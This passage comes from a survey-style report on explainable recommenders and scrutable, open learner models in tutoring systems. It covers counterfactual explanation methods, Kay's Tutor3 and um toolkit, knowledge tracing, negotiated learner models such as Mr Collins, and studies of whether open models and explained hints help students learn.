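The comparison with ratings also favoured ELIXIR. This kind of graph can record that a user likes an item, by adding a link, but has no easy way to record a dislike. The system that learned only from ratings therefore had to ignore much of what the students disliked, while ELIXIR could use their negative answers about pairs. A recommender that handles dislikes better might narrow the gap. (The researchers suggest trying ELIXIR with matrix factorisation for this reason.)

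Each student spent about ten hours judging the pairs for films and another ten for books, and was paid for it. The researchers found each judgement quick and easy, and the result with one pair per recommendation suggests that far fewer pairs would be enough. But the study doesn't show how many people would answer such questions for free.

ELIXIR lets users correct the recommender through its explanations. The items in an explanation come from the recommender's own scores, and a user's objections to them change later recommendations. But Alice never sees what the system learned from her answers. She said no to *Fight Club* and *Pulp Fiction* because of the violence, but the system might have learned to avoid crime films or films from the 1990s. What it learned is stored as 20 unlabelled numbers, so she can't check it. She can only judge more pairs and see whether the recommendations improve.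 With an editable profile, she could look for a line about violence and change it if it was wrong.

Using this sort of feedback is still unusual. *ELIXIR* appeared in 2021, but a 2026 survey, *Toward Explainability in Multimodal Recommendation*, lists training on users' corrections of explanations as a direction for future research.

### Neural and large recommenders

PRINCE can calculate exactly what happens when a user deletes an action. With a neural network, the action was part of the training data, so the only sure way to find out is to retrain the model without it. Retraining for every possible set of actions is impractical.

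*Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders* (Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy, 2021) presents ACCENT, a method that estimates how removing a user's past actions would change a recommendation. It uses influence functions, a statistical technique that approximates how a model would change if one training example were missing. Much like PRINCE, ACCENT then deletes the actions whose removal most reduces the recommended item's lead over a rival. One of its explanations is that a user was recommended *The Godfather Part II* because they had watched *Goodfellas* and *The Godfather*, and would otherwise have been recommended *Apt Pupil*.

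To check the explanations, Tran and colleagues retrained the models without the named actions, for 452 MovieLens users. The predicted replacement became the top recommendation about 82% of the time with one neural recommender and about 57% of the time with another, so a user of the second system who removed the named actions would often not get the predicted result. The researchers suggest retraining the model to check each explanation and continuing the search if it fails, but this would require much of the computation that the estimate was meant to avoid.

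Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *From Top-1 to Top-K*, retested eleven methods under the same conditions. One test used matrix factorisation and required each method to push a recommended item out of the top five, which is harder than moving it out of first place. LXR, the third method in the table, trains a separate model in advance to predict which past actions matter.

| Method | Success, Amazon | Success, MovieLens | Success, Yahoo music | Average actions changed, MovieLens |
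|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRINCE | 26% | 11% | 19% | 9.0 |
| ACCENT | 19% | 15% | 23% | 1.0 |
| LXR | 70% | 76% | 65% | 10.8 |

PRINCE's proof doesn't cover matrix factorisation, so its low scores don't contradict the proof. They do show how little of the guarantee holds with a different recommender. LXR succeeded far more often, but on MovieLens its explanations typically listed about eleven deletions, which is a lot for a user to read and consider.

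Nguyen and colleagues found bigger problems with neural networks that work on the whole graph of users and items. The most successful method on MovieLens pushed the item out of the top five 93% of the time, but changed about 221,000 links in a dataset of 575,000 interactions. Most of those links belonged to other people, so no user could act on such an explanation. On the Yahoo data, three of the six methods for these networks ran out of memory, and the others took between about three and a half and sixteen minutes per explanation. Better hardware than the two modest graphics processors they used would cut these times, but a service with millions of users would still need a much faster method.

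Exact searches are still possible for some simpler models. In *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations*, Černý, Němeček and colleagues (2025) used a general-purpose optimisation program on a linear recommender, with a median time of 11 seconds. They also tried a shortcut, lowering an item's score until it fell below the original score of the last item on the list. In about 30% of cases the item stayed on the list because the change had also lowered the other items' scores.

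Černý and colleagues are mainly concerned with whether the imagined change is believable. Someone who gave *Pulp Fiction* 4 stars might learn that *Kill Bill* would not have appeared if they had given *Pulp Fiction* 1 star. That may be true, but they were never likely to rate it so low. If 3 stars would have been enough, saying so is more useful, since people's ratings can easily vary by a star with their mood. Černý and colleagues therefore favour changes that fit the patterns in other users' data, even when this means changing somewhat more.

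Even when a set of actions is believable, the user still has to work out what the items have in common. *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (2026) uses a language model to do this. An existing method first finds past actions whose removal changes the recommendations. The language model then receives descriptions of those items and a sample of the user's other history, and writes an explanation. It might write that the user enjoys violent thrillers, a statement Alice could disagree with. However, the removal test supports only the choice of films, so the sentence about violence may be no more than a justification.

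## The Sydney Tutor system and the origin of scrutable user models

In the early 1990s, Judy Kay started from the user model and the reasons behind it, whereas counterfactual methods start from a recommendation and search for its causes. Her group at Sydney tried her approach in coaching programs for a text editor, in a film adviser and in a series of web-based tutors called Tutor.

### Why Kay opened the user model

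Early tutoring programs imitated human teachers, which according to Kay made them "complex, sophisticated and, very likely, inscrutable". John Self, another tutoring systems researcher, proposed letting students see the learner model, as Kay, Bartimote and colleagues (2022) recount in *Enhancing learning by Open Learner Model (OLM) driven data design*. Kay wanted students to see the reasoning behind the model as well.

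She looked back on her reasons in a position paper for *Les Contes du Mariage* (2015), a workshop volume edited by Porayska-Pomsta, McCalla and du Boulay. She wanted people to feel in control, and she regarded the learner model as the learner's personal data, which learners were entitled to see whether or not seeing it benefited them.

Kay's second reason is accountability. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization*, the paper on Tutor3, argues that electronic teachers should account for their actions "in terms of the real drivers for adaptation", which rules out justifications, however plausible. Kay adds that programmers become more accountable when they know learners will have access to the model.

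The third reason is better learning. A student who can see the model may find it easier to reflect on their progress and plan what to do next. Kay also thought it inconsistent to expect students to take responsibility for their learning while an incomprehensible system managed it for them. This is a claim about what happens when people use the model, so it needs evidence. The early evidence was suggestive at best. In *The um toolkit for cooperative user modelling* (1994), Kay reported experimental results from the text-editor coaches suggesting an association between the user model and learning more. An association like that could also arise because keener learners take more interest in their models. (Most of the later evidence comes from tutoring systems that estimate what a student knows.)

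Scrutability also had a practical purpose, because user models are often wrong and users can catch some of the errors. Critics had complained that adaptive systems infer too much from too little information. Kay and Kummerfeld's presentation *From data to personal user models for life-long, life-wide learners* (2023) lists several causes of error. Systems cannot directly observe much of what they try to model, old data goes out of date as people change, and a learner's state of mind depends on context. People also have limited insight into themselves and may not answer questions honestly, so their corrections can be wrong too.

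### The um toolkit and accretion

Most programs that store a fact about someone overwrite it when they get a newer one. If a program replaces "interested in Flipper films: no" with "yes", it loses the old value and usually the reason for the change. Kay's um toolkit for building user models kept the reasons by storing each belief as an attribute with a value and a list of evidence for and against it. Each piece of evidence had a time, a source and a type. The type could record, for example, that the evidence came from a program observing the user, from the user's own statement, or from an assumption the system made because the user seemed to belong to a certain group.

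Kay's group calls this way of storing evidence accretion. Personis' *Introduction*, the documentation for the group's later user-modelling software, describes how it works:

1. An application tells the model something about the user.
2. The model adds the time, the source and the type of evidence, and appends the result to the list for that attribute.
3. When an application needs a value, it asks the model. A filter selects the evidence that this application may use.
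4. A function called a resolver interprets the selected evidence and returns a value.

The model therefore stores evidence and works out a value only when an application requests one. Different applications can get different values from the same evidence. For example, one resolver might report a person's location as a room number and another as "at work". Since nothing overwrites the old evidence, a user can ask what location the system inferred for them on a certain date, or how their taste in music has changed.

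Suppose Jane, the reader of Kay's imaginary newspaper Mynews, wants to correct her model. It contains one high rating that she gave a Flipper film years ago and four orders from the online film service. Each counts as 1, meaning interested. She adds a statement that she is not interested, which counts as 0. Whether the headlines change depends on the resolver.

| How the resolver interprets the evidence | Before Jane's correction | After |
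|---|---|---|
| Average of all the evidence | 1 | 0.83 |
| Average, leaving out the film orders | 1 | 0.5 |
| Jane's most recent statement or rating only | 1 | 0 |

With the first resolver, Jane will probably keep seeing Flipper headlines even after correcting her model. She can find out why, because the list shows all six pieces of evidence, and she may decide to exclude the film service as a source. If she bought the films for a niece, excluding the service is the better correction, because it also excludes evidence from the next film she orders.

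Keeping the source of each belief also helps when users edit their models and enter false information. A student could claim to understand loops in order to skip the exercises, for example. Kay argues that the system should be able to distinguish beliefs based on what the user volunteered from those based on watching them solve problems. The false claim then doesn't destroy the other evidence, and a tutoring program can choose a resolver that gives it little weight.

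But this protection also weakens the user's control, because a program that can disregard a false statement can also disregard a true one. Accretion guarantees that a correction is recorded, but not that any application will act on it. To know whether Mynews will act on her correction, Jane would need to see which resolver it uses as well as the evidence in her model.

A user also needs to understand the entries in her model. One of Kay's examples for Mynews is a preference for "Carr-Boyd music", which means little to someone who doesn't know that Carr-Boyd is an Australian composer. In a mathematics tutor, a pupil might see a score for "minuend", the number from which another is subtracted. Learner models often need terms that learners don't know, so a scrutable one has to include explanations of its vocabulary.

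### From Tutor to Tutor3

A record of the evidence for a system's belief about a student doesn't show how that belief affected the page on the screen. Marek Czarkowski and Kay worked on this problem in Tutor, which adapted written course material to each student.

*Bringing Scrutability to Adaptive Hypertext Teaching* (Czarkowski and Kay, 2000) describes the first version of Tutor and its use in a large first-year university course. Students could see which parts of their learner model had affected a page, and could change the model at any time. Of the 113 students who registered in the field trial, 29% (about 33) explored the adaptivity, and 27% of that group (about 9) checked what Tutor had included and where it had left something out. The researchers thought the trial fairly successful, but they also found faults. Tutor showed students the material it had added for them, but only the location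 of the material it had omitted. Some students didn't realise that they could change their answers to the profile questions later.

Tutor2 was meant to fix these problems. In tests, students could not use it to understand and control the adaptation, so the researchers completely redesigned the explanations for Tutor3.

Tutor3 begins each unit with a set of questions, such as whether the student wants to learn the material or revise it, how many examples they like, and whether they are interested in historical background. The student's answers make up the whole learner model. The course author marks fragments of each page with the answers a student must have given to see them. A fragment can be a paragraph or a single word. In an introductory course on the Unix operating system, one sentence began "By the end of this course you will have", followed by "learnt" or "revised", depending on the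 student's objective. Students who were revising also got an extra paragraph.

An adapted page has a link at the bottom labelled "How was this page adapted to you?" Clicking it opens a list of the profile questions that affected the page, with the student's current answers. A "show me" link next to an answer opens a copy of the page in a new window, where material included because of the answer has a green background and material excluded because of it has a red one. For a student who is revising, the word "revised" and the extra paragraph are green, and the word "learnt" is red. Pointing at an icon in the green text shows the rule that the content appears if the answer to this question is "revise". If nothing on a page depends on the profile, a note stating this replaces the link.

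Tutor3 combines a cause-and-effect explanation with an editable model. The explanation shows which of the student's answers caused each change, and the red text gives a good idea of what another answer would have produced. An icon on every page links to the profile, where the student can change the answer before viewing the page again. Unlike Alice with ELIXIR, a Tutor3 student can see what the system believes about them, how that belief affects the page, and what happens when they change it.

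Tutor3 owes much of this clarity to its very simple learner model. The system makes no inferences, so it can't draw a wrong conclusion from a purchase or a test score, and students have only their own answers to correct. It also has no conflicting evidence to resolve. The researchers kept the model simple because it seemed unwise to move on to more complex ones before showing that people could scrutinise a simple one.

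### Testing Tutor3 with five people

Even the simple model was hard to scrutinise. The researchers had five people think aloud while working through part of the Unix course. Each played Fred, an invented student with given goals and interests, so that all five would see the same pages. Their worksheet tasks were to find out what Tutor3 had adapted, predict how a sentence would read if Fred's objective changed, and then change the objective.

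| Participant | Found the explanation | Changed the profile | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, adult | With help | No, could not find the profile | 50 minutes |
| 2, adult | With help | Yes | 31 minutes |
| 3, computer science student | With help, late in the session | Yes | 20 minutes |
| 4, computer science student | Unaided | Yes | 22 minutes |
| 5, school pupil | A browser fault opened it | Yes | 28 minutes |

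Participant 5 never had to look for the link. Of the four people who did, only one found it unaided, even though their worksheet told them there was something to find. Once they reached the coloured page, they generally understood it.

All five participants understood that the profile answers controlled the adaptation. After filling in the profile, though, one believed they couldn't influence the adaptation, another thought they might be able to but didn't know how, and a third didn't realise they could change their answers later. The screen they had just used said that they could change the profile at any time.

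Participant 3 missed the explanation at first and instead changed the answer, returned to the lesson and looked for differences. This worked for material that Tutor3 had included but not for material it had left out. This suggests why the red text matters, since people have little chance of noticing what a system leaves out.

A study of five people can expose problems with an interface but is far too small to estimate how common those problems are. The participants were also told to correct Fred's profile, so the study tested whether people can scrutinise a system, not whether they would want to. In *Giving Learners a Real Sense of Control Over Adaptivity*, Czarkowski and Kay (2006) concluded from their evaluation of Tutor3 that users expect a system to adapt to them but do not expect to control how it adapts.

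Czarkowski then developed SASY, a framework for building scrutable pages on any subject. His doctoral thesis, *A scrutable adaptive hypertext* (2006), explores and evaluates several kinds of tools for inspecting and controlling the personalisation, and gives guidelines for designing them. According to the thesis, people will seldom use such tools because doing so interrupts their main task. Ideally, the tools should therefore need no training, even for someone who has never used them or hasn't used them for a long time.

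### Questions a learner should be able to answer

The Tutor3 worksheet tested scrutability with questions that people tried to answer using the system. The chapter *Scrutable AIED* generalizes this method by proposing a set of benchmark questions, at least some of which a learner should be able to answer using the system. Developers can choose the questions first and check the system against them as they build it, much as programmers write tests before code.

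Kay and her co-authors have published similar questions elsewhere. For a system that rates a student's knowledge, Kay and colleagues suggest four:

- Why does the system rate my knowledge of this topic at this level?
- Which activities or assessments determine the rating?
- Can I trust it?
- What can I do to improve it?

The answer to the third question often depends on something only the student knows. A student who looks up the evidence behind a high rating for loops may remember getting a lot of help with the quizzes and conclude that the rating is too high. If there is hardly any evidence, they may decide that the rating is unreliable and could be too high or too low.

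Kay and Kummerfeld give a longer list of requirements for a personal model that several applications share over many years. Users should be able to find out what raw data the model keeps, where it comes from and how to block a source. They should also be able to find out how the system turns the data into beliefs, and how to change or remove a step in that process. They should be able to see where their data and model go, and when and how an application has used a particular belief.

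Tutor3 does well on the last of these, since it shows how each answer changed the page, and it has no inference process to question. A model built by accretion is strong on the first two, but its owner depends on each application to reveal how it used the values it received. A system can therefore be scrutable in one part and closed in another, and a list of questions makes it easier to identify which parts are scrutable.

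### The objection from effort

Kay acknowledges that learners may not bother with scrutable systems. More control means more work for them and may distract them from learning. She cites the long preference files of Microsoft Word as a warning. Some learners would rather have a teacher take charge, and for them the extra features are "bloatware". Commercial developers may also prefer to spend their money on attractive animations.

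Kay replies that scrutability can be worthwhile even if people rarely use it. She expects them to spend only a small part of their time on it, perhaps when they look back at the end of an activity, and to go for very long periods without exerting any control. But she thinks they should be able to take control when they choose. She considers this essential for the learner model in particular, since it contains personal information and may follow the learner from one program to another for years.

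This reply supports some of her reasons better than others. It works well for personal data, since the fact that few people ask to see their medical records is no reason to abolish their right to see them. It works fairly well for accountability, since a programmer who knows that any student might look has a reason to be careful even if hardly any do. A single student who finds a bad rule can also report it for the whole class.

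It does much less for learning, because people can't reflect on a model they never open. It also does much less for accuracy, because errors in a person's model stay there until that person notices them. If about 9 students in 113 check what a tutor has included and left out, the other 104 get these benefits only if the system provides them in some other way.

The field-trial figures don't show why most students left the feature alone. They may have been content with what they saw, uninterested, or unaware that they could look. Kay's reply covers the first two groups, who chose not to take control, but not people who don't know they have the choice. The Tutor3 study suggests there may be many of them. They are also hard to reach, since people overlooked both the link on every adapted page of Tutor3 and the message on its profile screen. The researchers suggested adding a short tutorial, but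 acknowledged that it would help only if students did it.

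## Tutoring systems that show learners the estimate of their knowledge

Tutor3's learner model held only the answers that students had given about themselves. Many other tutoring systems estimate what a student knows from their work on exercises. Both the estimate and the student's own judgment can be wrong, which makes a learner model harder to correct than a taste profile. If a film recommender lists "likes horror" and the user says they don't, the user is almost certainly right, and a mistake would lead to only one dull evening. A student who says they understand fractions may be mistaken, and if the system accepts this, they miss the practice that would have revealed the mistake.

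Students have information that the tutoring system lacks, such as whether they guessed an answer, copied it from a friend, or mistyped one they knew. A designer therefore has to decide how much weight to give a student's account relative to the system's evidence.

### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Bayesian knowledge tracing is a standard way to estimate mastery. For each skill, the tutor stores the probability that the student has mastered it and updates this number after every answer. The method needs four settings, shown here with example values:

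- **Prior (0.4):** the probability that the student has mastered the skill before answering.
- **Slip (0.1):** the probability that a student who has mastered the skill answers wrongly anyway.
- **Guess (0.2):** the probability that a student who hasn't mastered it answers correctly anyway.
- **Learning rate (0.15):** the probability that a student who hasn't mastered it does so while working on the problem.

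Imagine 100 students who all have an estimate of 0.4, so that 40 of them know the skill and 60 don't. Of the 40, 36 answer correctly and 4 slip. Of the 60, 12 guess correctly and 48 get it wrong. That makes 48 correct answers, 36 of them from students who know the skill, so a correct answer raises the estimate to 36 ÷ 48 = 0.75. Only 4 of the 52 wrong answers come from students who know the skill, so a wrong answer lowers it to about 0.08. As a formula, the estimate after a correct answer is

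estimate × (1 − slip) ÷ [estimate × (1 − slip) + (1 − estimate) × guess].

The tutor then allows for learning. A student at 0.75 has a 0.25 chance of not knowing the skill yet, and the tutor adds 15% of that chance to the estimate, giving 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15 ≈ 0.79. A second correct answer raises the estimate to about 0.95, a common threshold for treating a skill as mastered.

The Cognitive Tutor, a mathematics program from Carnegie Mellon University that many American schools use, shows these probabilities to students. *Students' Understanding of Their Student Model* (Long and Aleven, 2011) describes its "skillometer", a set of bars that grow as the student progresses and turn gold when the tutor considers a skill mastered. The bars faithfully show the tutor's estimates, but students who disagree with a bar can't change it.

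### Three ways to treat "I know this"

Suppose the estimate is 0.4 and the student claims to know the skill. The tutor could overwrite its estimate, treat the claim as one more piece of evidence, or test the student.

To count the claim as evidence, the tutor needs figures for how often students make it when they have mastered a skill and when they haven't. If the figures are 80% and 50%, 32 of the 40 students who know the skill make the claim, and so do 30 of the 60 who don't. The estimate rises to 32 ÷ 62, or about 0.52. The table shows what happens next under each treatment, leaving out the learning rate.

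| Treatment of the claim | Estimate after the claim | If the next answer is correct | If the next answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite with 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overwrite with 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Count as evidence | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| Set a test | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.08 |

Overwriting the estimate with 1 is permanent because it leaves zero probability that the student doesn't know the skill, so the tutor treats every later mistake as a slip. If the estimate is overwritten with 0.95, wrong answers can still lower it, but a tutor that stops setting exercises at 0.95 won't receive any.

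A test is safer, though it takes the student's time and one question provides only limited evidence. With these settings, one in five students who don't know the skill would pass a one-question test.

The value of counting a student's claim to know a skill as evidence depends on how well students judge themselves. Long and Aleven surveyed students at a high school near Pittsburgh who had used the Cognitive Tutor for at least three years. They asked 35 of them about two skills each, one that the tutor rated above 0.6 and one that it rated below 0.4, without saying which was which. On average, the students rated their mastery at 4.97 out of 7 for the higher-rated skill and 5.16 for the lower-rated one. When asked, 24 said they were good at the higher-rated skill and 25 said they were good at the lower-rated one.

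If students had really mastered the skills the tutor rated high and not the ones it rated low, "I'm good at this" would give practically no information about mastery. In the calculation above, it would move the estimate from 0.4 to 0.39. The students may have been somewhat better at judging themselves than this suggests, because the survey used the skillometer's short names for the skills, and their teacher said that some of these confused even her. Only about a quarter of the students gave an example of a problem that used the skill. The tutor's ratings could also have been wrong, though Long and Aleven thought this less likely because so much research had gone into them.

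Students may judge a particular answer more reliably than their mastery of a skill. Students who guess correctly usually know they guessed, but knowledge tracing uses only the fact that the answer was correct. If a student reports a guess, the tutor could discard that answer and lower its estimate from 0.75 back to 0.4. The student would be correcting the evidence, much as Kay's Jane could exclude her film orders, and would not have to judge their own mastery.

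### Models that students can edit or dispute

An editable learner model lets the student overwrite the system's estimate of their knowledge. In a comparison by Mabbott and Bull (2006) that Conati and colleagues discuss, students liked the editable model least. They didn't trust their own judgement and expected more support from the system. Conati and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal. They also cite a more recent learning environment in which students build and edit a model, and learning improved significantly. But the environment also offers targeted help when students struggle, so the gain can't be credited to editing alone.

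In Mr Collins, which Susan Bull developed at the University of Edinburgh in the 1990s, the student and the system negotiate the model of what the student knows. The system teaches twelve rules for placing object pronouns in European Portuguese. Bull, Pain and Brna (1995) explain that building the model with the student is meant both to make students reflect and to improve the model.

*Collaborative Student Modelling in Foreign Language Learning* (Bull, 1997) describes how the negotiation works in Mr Collins. For each rule, the system stores the student's confidence and its own confidence in the student, both rated as "very sure", "almost sure", "unsure" or "very unsure". The student's rating is an average of the confidence they reported on their last five attempts, and the system's rating is based on how those attempts went. In one example, the student's rating for pronouns in negative sentences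 is "unsure", while the system's is "very sure". Ratings one step apart count as compatible, but these are two steps apart, so they are grounds for negotiation.

The student can change their own rating at any time. Mr Collins may point out that it doesn't fit their recent work, but they can insist on it without giving a reason. Changing the system's rating is harder. If a student wants to raise it from "unsure" to "very sure", Mr Collins offers several ways to proceed:

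1. The student can accept the existing rating or look at the model again.
2. They can ask for the reasons. Mr Collins then lists their last five sentences and the likely causes of their errors. In the example, only two were correct, two showed the influence of Spanish, and one lacked a hyphen.
3. They can accept a compromise of "almost sure".
4. They can defend their claim by placing a pronoun in a new sentence. If they get it right, the system accepts the claim.

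Keeping two ratings gives students the final say on their confidence but not on their knowledge. The compromise resembles counting the student's claim as evidence, because the student gains a level without answering anything new. The test is generous by the standards of knowledge tracing, where one correct answer would raise an estimate of 0.4 only to 0.75. Bull was mainly interested in how students could learn from the model, and treated its use in adapting the teaching as a separate question.

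She also used a paper test of 25 sentences to check whether students would state their confidence and revise their answers. The analysis covers twelve students. After the test, they received the rules with examples and could change their answers, without being told which ones were wrong. Eight corrected about half of their misplaced pronouns, and the other four changed none. No one moved a correctly placed pronoun to a wrong position. Their confidence made no clear difference to whether they corrected an error.

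The same results show that students' confidence can be misleading. The twelve students misplaced 86 pronouns, and they were "very sure" or "almost sure" of 40 of those answers. A tutor that overwrote its model whenever a student felt sure would have recorded many of these errors as knowledge.

A rating for a rule doesn't show why a student gets it wrong. In a questionnaire after the test, Bull asked four students about the same mistake, putting a pronoun after a conditional verb instead of inside it. One knew that the verb was conditional but had the wrong rule. Two others hadn't recognised the verb as conditional and didn't hold that wrong rule. The fourth was unsure. Their written answers alone could not have shown these different causes, so the Mr Collins system asks the student directly when it can't determine which mistaken belief caused an error.

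STyLE-OLM, which Vania Dimitrova developed at the University of Leeds, extends negotiation into a structured dialogue about the student's beliefs, in this case about financial terminology. The student and the system exchange statements as diagrams of boxed concepts joined by labelled relations, and the student chooses a type for each statement they make, such as a claim, question, challenge or agreement. For example, a student who had confused shares with bonds could state how they thought the two were related, and the system could ask them to justify it. The system records what each side has committed to and revises the learner model from the exchange. This can reveal a misconception that a single rating would not show, but it takes the student much more effort than clicking on a bar, and the designer has to represent the subject in enough detail for the system to argue about it.

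Mabbott and Bull's own negotiated model is closer to Mr Collins. When a student disagrees with an estimate, the system shows earlier answers that support it. If the student still disagrees, they can try to change the estimate by answering targeted questions. According to Conati and colleagues, students preferred and trusted models in which both the student and the system have to justify their assessments.

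### Does an open model help students learn?

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in education* (Khosravi, Buckingham Shum and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments with SQL-Tutor and an equation tutor as demonstrations that open learner models improve learning. Both sets of experiments found benefits only for particular students or under particular conditions, and students could not correct the model in either set.

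SQL-Tutor teaches SQL, a language for querying databases. *Evaluating the Effect of Open Student Models on Self-Assessment* (Mitrovic and Martin, 2007) compared students who could see a simple version of the system's model of their knowledge with students who could not. The model appeared as skill meters for the main concepts when students asked for it or were choosing a new problem. Less able students with access did significantly better than those without it. Across the whole class, the two groups' final test scores did not differ significantly. Among the more able students, those with access abandoned fewer problems.

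Seeing the model is the most likely source of these benefits, perhaps because it helped students choose what to practise next. Mitrovic and Martin also report that open models can help students learn to select better problems. A benefit for one part of a class, with no clear difference overall, is weaker evidence than a general improvement. But it would make sense if stronger students already had a fair idea of what they knew, and SQL-Tutor's more able students were better at assessing their own knowledge.

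Long and Aleven (2013), in *Supporting Students' Self-Regulated Learning with an Open Learner Model*, added self-assessment to an equation tutor's display of skill bars. The tutor hid the bars while students worked on a problem. Afterwards it asked them how well they could solve problems at that level, whether they had mastered the level's skills, and which skill they knew least well. Only then could they click to see the bars, which appeared in their old positions and moved to the new ones a second later. The movement gave students feedback on both their self-assessments and their work.

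Long and Aleven randomly assigned 62 seventh-graders to four groups. Two groups had the open model and two didn't, and within each pair one group could choose the level of the next problem. The students used the tutor for five 41-minute class periods, and the analysis covered the 56 who finished all five levels. Students with the open model scored higher on the final test (p = 0.031), a medium-sized effect by the usual convention. Choosing the level made no significant difference to the scores.

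The advantage looks less secure given the scores from before the experiment. This table averages scores across the two groups with the model and, separately, across the two without it.

| Type of question | Open model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving equations | Yes | 50% | 70% |
| Solving equations | No | 42% | 63% |
| Understanding concepts | Yes | 48% | 53% |
| Understanding concepts | No | 41% | 41% |

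The students with the open model started ahead, although the initial differences between the four groups were not statistically significant. Students with and without the open model both improved by about 20 percentage points on solving equations, which is what the tutor taught. The open-model groups increased their lead only on the true-or-false questions about concepts, and about half of their final lead on those questions was present from the start. They also needed fewer hints and made fewer mistakes while working, which is a separate sign that the model helped.

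A second, larger experiment, published in 2017, did not confirm a general advantage for the open model. Students with the open model learned more than those without it when they also shared control over which problem came next. The benefit may therefore depend on letting students act on what they learn about their own knowledge. The two experiments had 302 students in total.

The same students saw the bars and assessed themselves, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. Long and Aleven credit the self-assessment, which may have reminded students of their errors and how they had fixed them. But their data on how accurately students judged themselves give this little support. Students rated how well they could solve each test equation before solving it, and the groups did not differ significantly in how closely these ratings matched their results, before or after using the tutor.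 If self-assessment did help, it may have done so by making students think about the problem they had just finished, whether or not they judged themselves correctly.

Other evidence suggests that seeing a model can improve self-assessment. In *Impact of Open Social Student Modeling on Self-Assessment of Performance*, Somyürek and Brusilovsky (2015) followed graduate students on a database course for 11 weeks. The students became better at assessing their own SQL performance both with a model of their own progress and with a "social" version that let them compare themselves with classmates.

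Outside problem-solving, Conati and colleagues describe TARDIS, which coaches young people at risk of unemployment through simulated job interviews. It shows them its assessment of qualities such as the energy in their voice, and lets them inspect the signals behind it. In a controlled study of 28 people aged 16 to 18, key interview behaviours improved significantly among the 14 who saw the system's model of them. They couldn't correct the model, so the gain didn't come from editing it. However, practitioners also use the displays to discuss each interview with the young person, and these conversations could account for part of the benefit.

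### Students who overrate or underrate themselves

Students can overrate themselves by mistake or to avoid work. One of the five students Long and Aleven interviewed about the skillometer said that letting people pick their own problems could be useful, but that they might "just choose problems that were easier". All five sometimes disagreed with the skillometer's bars, but none wanted to choose problems in place of the tutor.

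Underrating matters too, though it usually does less damage. If a student who knows a skill says they don't, and the tutor's estimate is overwritten with 0.05, four correct answers in a row bring it back above 0.95 with the settings used earlier. The four unnecessary exercises are tedious but not harmful. But if a student who doesn't know the skill gets the estimate raised to 0.95, the tutor may not set any further exercises that would reveal the error. A cautious designer might therefore let students lower an estimate freely but require a test before raising it.

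Such a rule assumes that students care about the estimate. The skillometer survey found no clear sign that disagreeing with the bars made students think more about their learning. Of the 30 students who said they sometimes disagreed with the bars, 19 said they reflected on what they had learned at the end of a section, compared with 13 of the 17 who didn't disagree. The teacher thought most of her students just wanted to turn the bars gold and move on. The five students interviewed said the display encouraged them to keep working, but a display that students treat as a progress bar may not teach them much about what they know.

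Some recent systems give students control over how the tutor uses its estimate, but not over the estimate itself. Borchers, Ooge and colleagues (2025), in *How Learner Control and Explainable Learning Analytics About Skill Mastery*, combined displays of mastery with three levels of control over practice problems, ranging from full software control to full student control. In *Exploring shared control in upper primary school learners* (2025), 98 fifth-graders practised three mathematics topics while an app showed their progress. They could ask for easy, medium or hard problems, and the software picked matching ones. The pupils fell into four groups according to how they used this control. The study was exploratory, so it can't establish that the display or the choice improved their learning. But pupils can ask for harder problems without having to prove what they know, and their answers will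 soon show whether the problems were too hard.

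## Explaining and steering recommended exercises and course material

Educational recommenders choose a student's next exercise, video or hint, usually based on an estimate of what the student knows. Researchers have tried explaining these choices to students and letting students steer them. Most of their experiments measured whether students trusted or liked the result, and few measured whether students learned more.

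### Explaining why a tutor gave a hint

In *Toward Personalized XAI*, Conati, Barral and colleagues (2019) added explanations to a tutor for university students. It teaches an algorithm for constraint satisfaction problems, in which a set of choices must fit together, as in a timetable. Students try the algorithm in an interactive simulation, and the tutor gives hints on using the simulation better. It picks them in three steps:

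1. **Learning from earlier students.** Software sorted 110 earlier students into those who had learned more and those who had learned less, and extracted rules describing how each group behaved. One rule for the group that learned less is that they often reset the problem.
2. **Classifying the new student.** After every action, the tutor checks which rules the student's behaviour matches. Each rule has a weight. The student's score for a group is the weight of the matching rules divided by the weight of all that group's rules.
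3. **Ranking the hints.** If the student resembles the group that learned less, the tutor ranks the possible hints by the weights of the rules behind them and shows the top one.

In one example, a student matches rules worth 432 out of 1,383 for the group that learned less, and 0 out of 376 for the other group. The scores are 0.31 and 0, so the tutor gives a hint. Advice to reset less often ranks first with 98 points, and advice to rely less on automatic solving has 87.

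A button on the hint opens as many as six pages of explanation, which include these figures. Conati and colleagues left out some of the process to keep the pages manageable, so the explanation is faithful but incomplete. It also gives students no way to correct the tutor. A student who resets often to compare approaches can read why the hint appeared, but can't mark the tutor's interpretation as wrong.

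Seventy-two students took part in the study, but 25 received no hints because the tutor classified them as not needing any. Of the other 47 students, 30 could open explanations of the hints and 17 could not. Twenty-four of the 30 opened at least one explanation. Those 24 spent an average of 38.5 seconds per hint looking at explanations, though individual averages ranged from under a second to 140 seconds. Nobody opened the page on how the tutor calculates a hint's rank.

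Compared with the 17 students who had no explanations, these 24 trusted the hints more, found them more helpful and were keener to have them again. They did not learn noticeably more. From the test before using the tutor to the one after, they gained 49% of the available points on average, compared with 45% for the other group (p = 0.7).

The comparison left out the six students who never opened an explanation, some of whom hadn't wanted hints. The group without explanations probably included similar students, and their ratings still counted. Part of the difference in trust may therefore reflect who was in each group.

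Students who scored low on conscientiousness seemed to learn more with explanations, and those who scored high seemed to learn less (p = 0.035 for the difference in effect). The researchers tested eleven traits, so one result of this strength could easily be chance. But it led to a follow-up experiment, reported in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (Bahel, Sriram and Conati, 2024), with only students who had low conscientiousness and little inclination towards effortful thinking. For one group, the first page of the explanation opened automatically beside each hint, and if students closed the explanation within 27 seconds, a message encouraged them to keep reading. The other group had to click a button to open the explanation, as in the earlier experiment.

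| | Opened automatically (20 students) | Opened on request (16 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Time looking at explanations, per hint | 34 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Share of available points gained | 70% | 20% |

The first group also reported understanding the hints better. They tended to find the explanations more confusing and distracting, but these differences weren't statistically significant.

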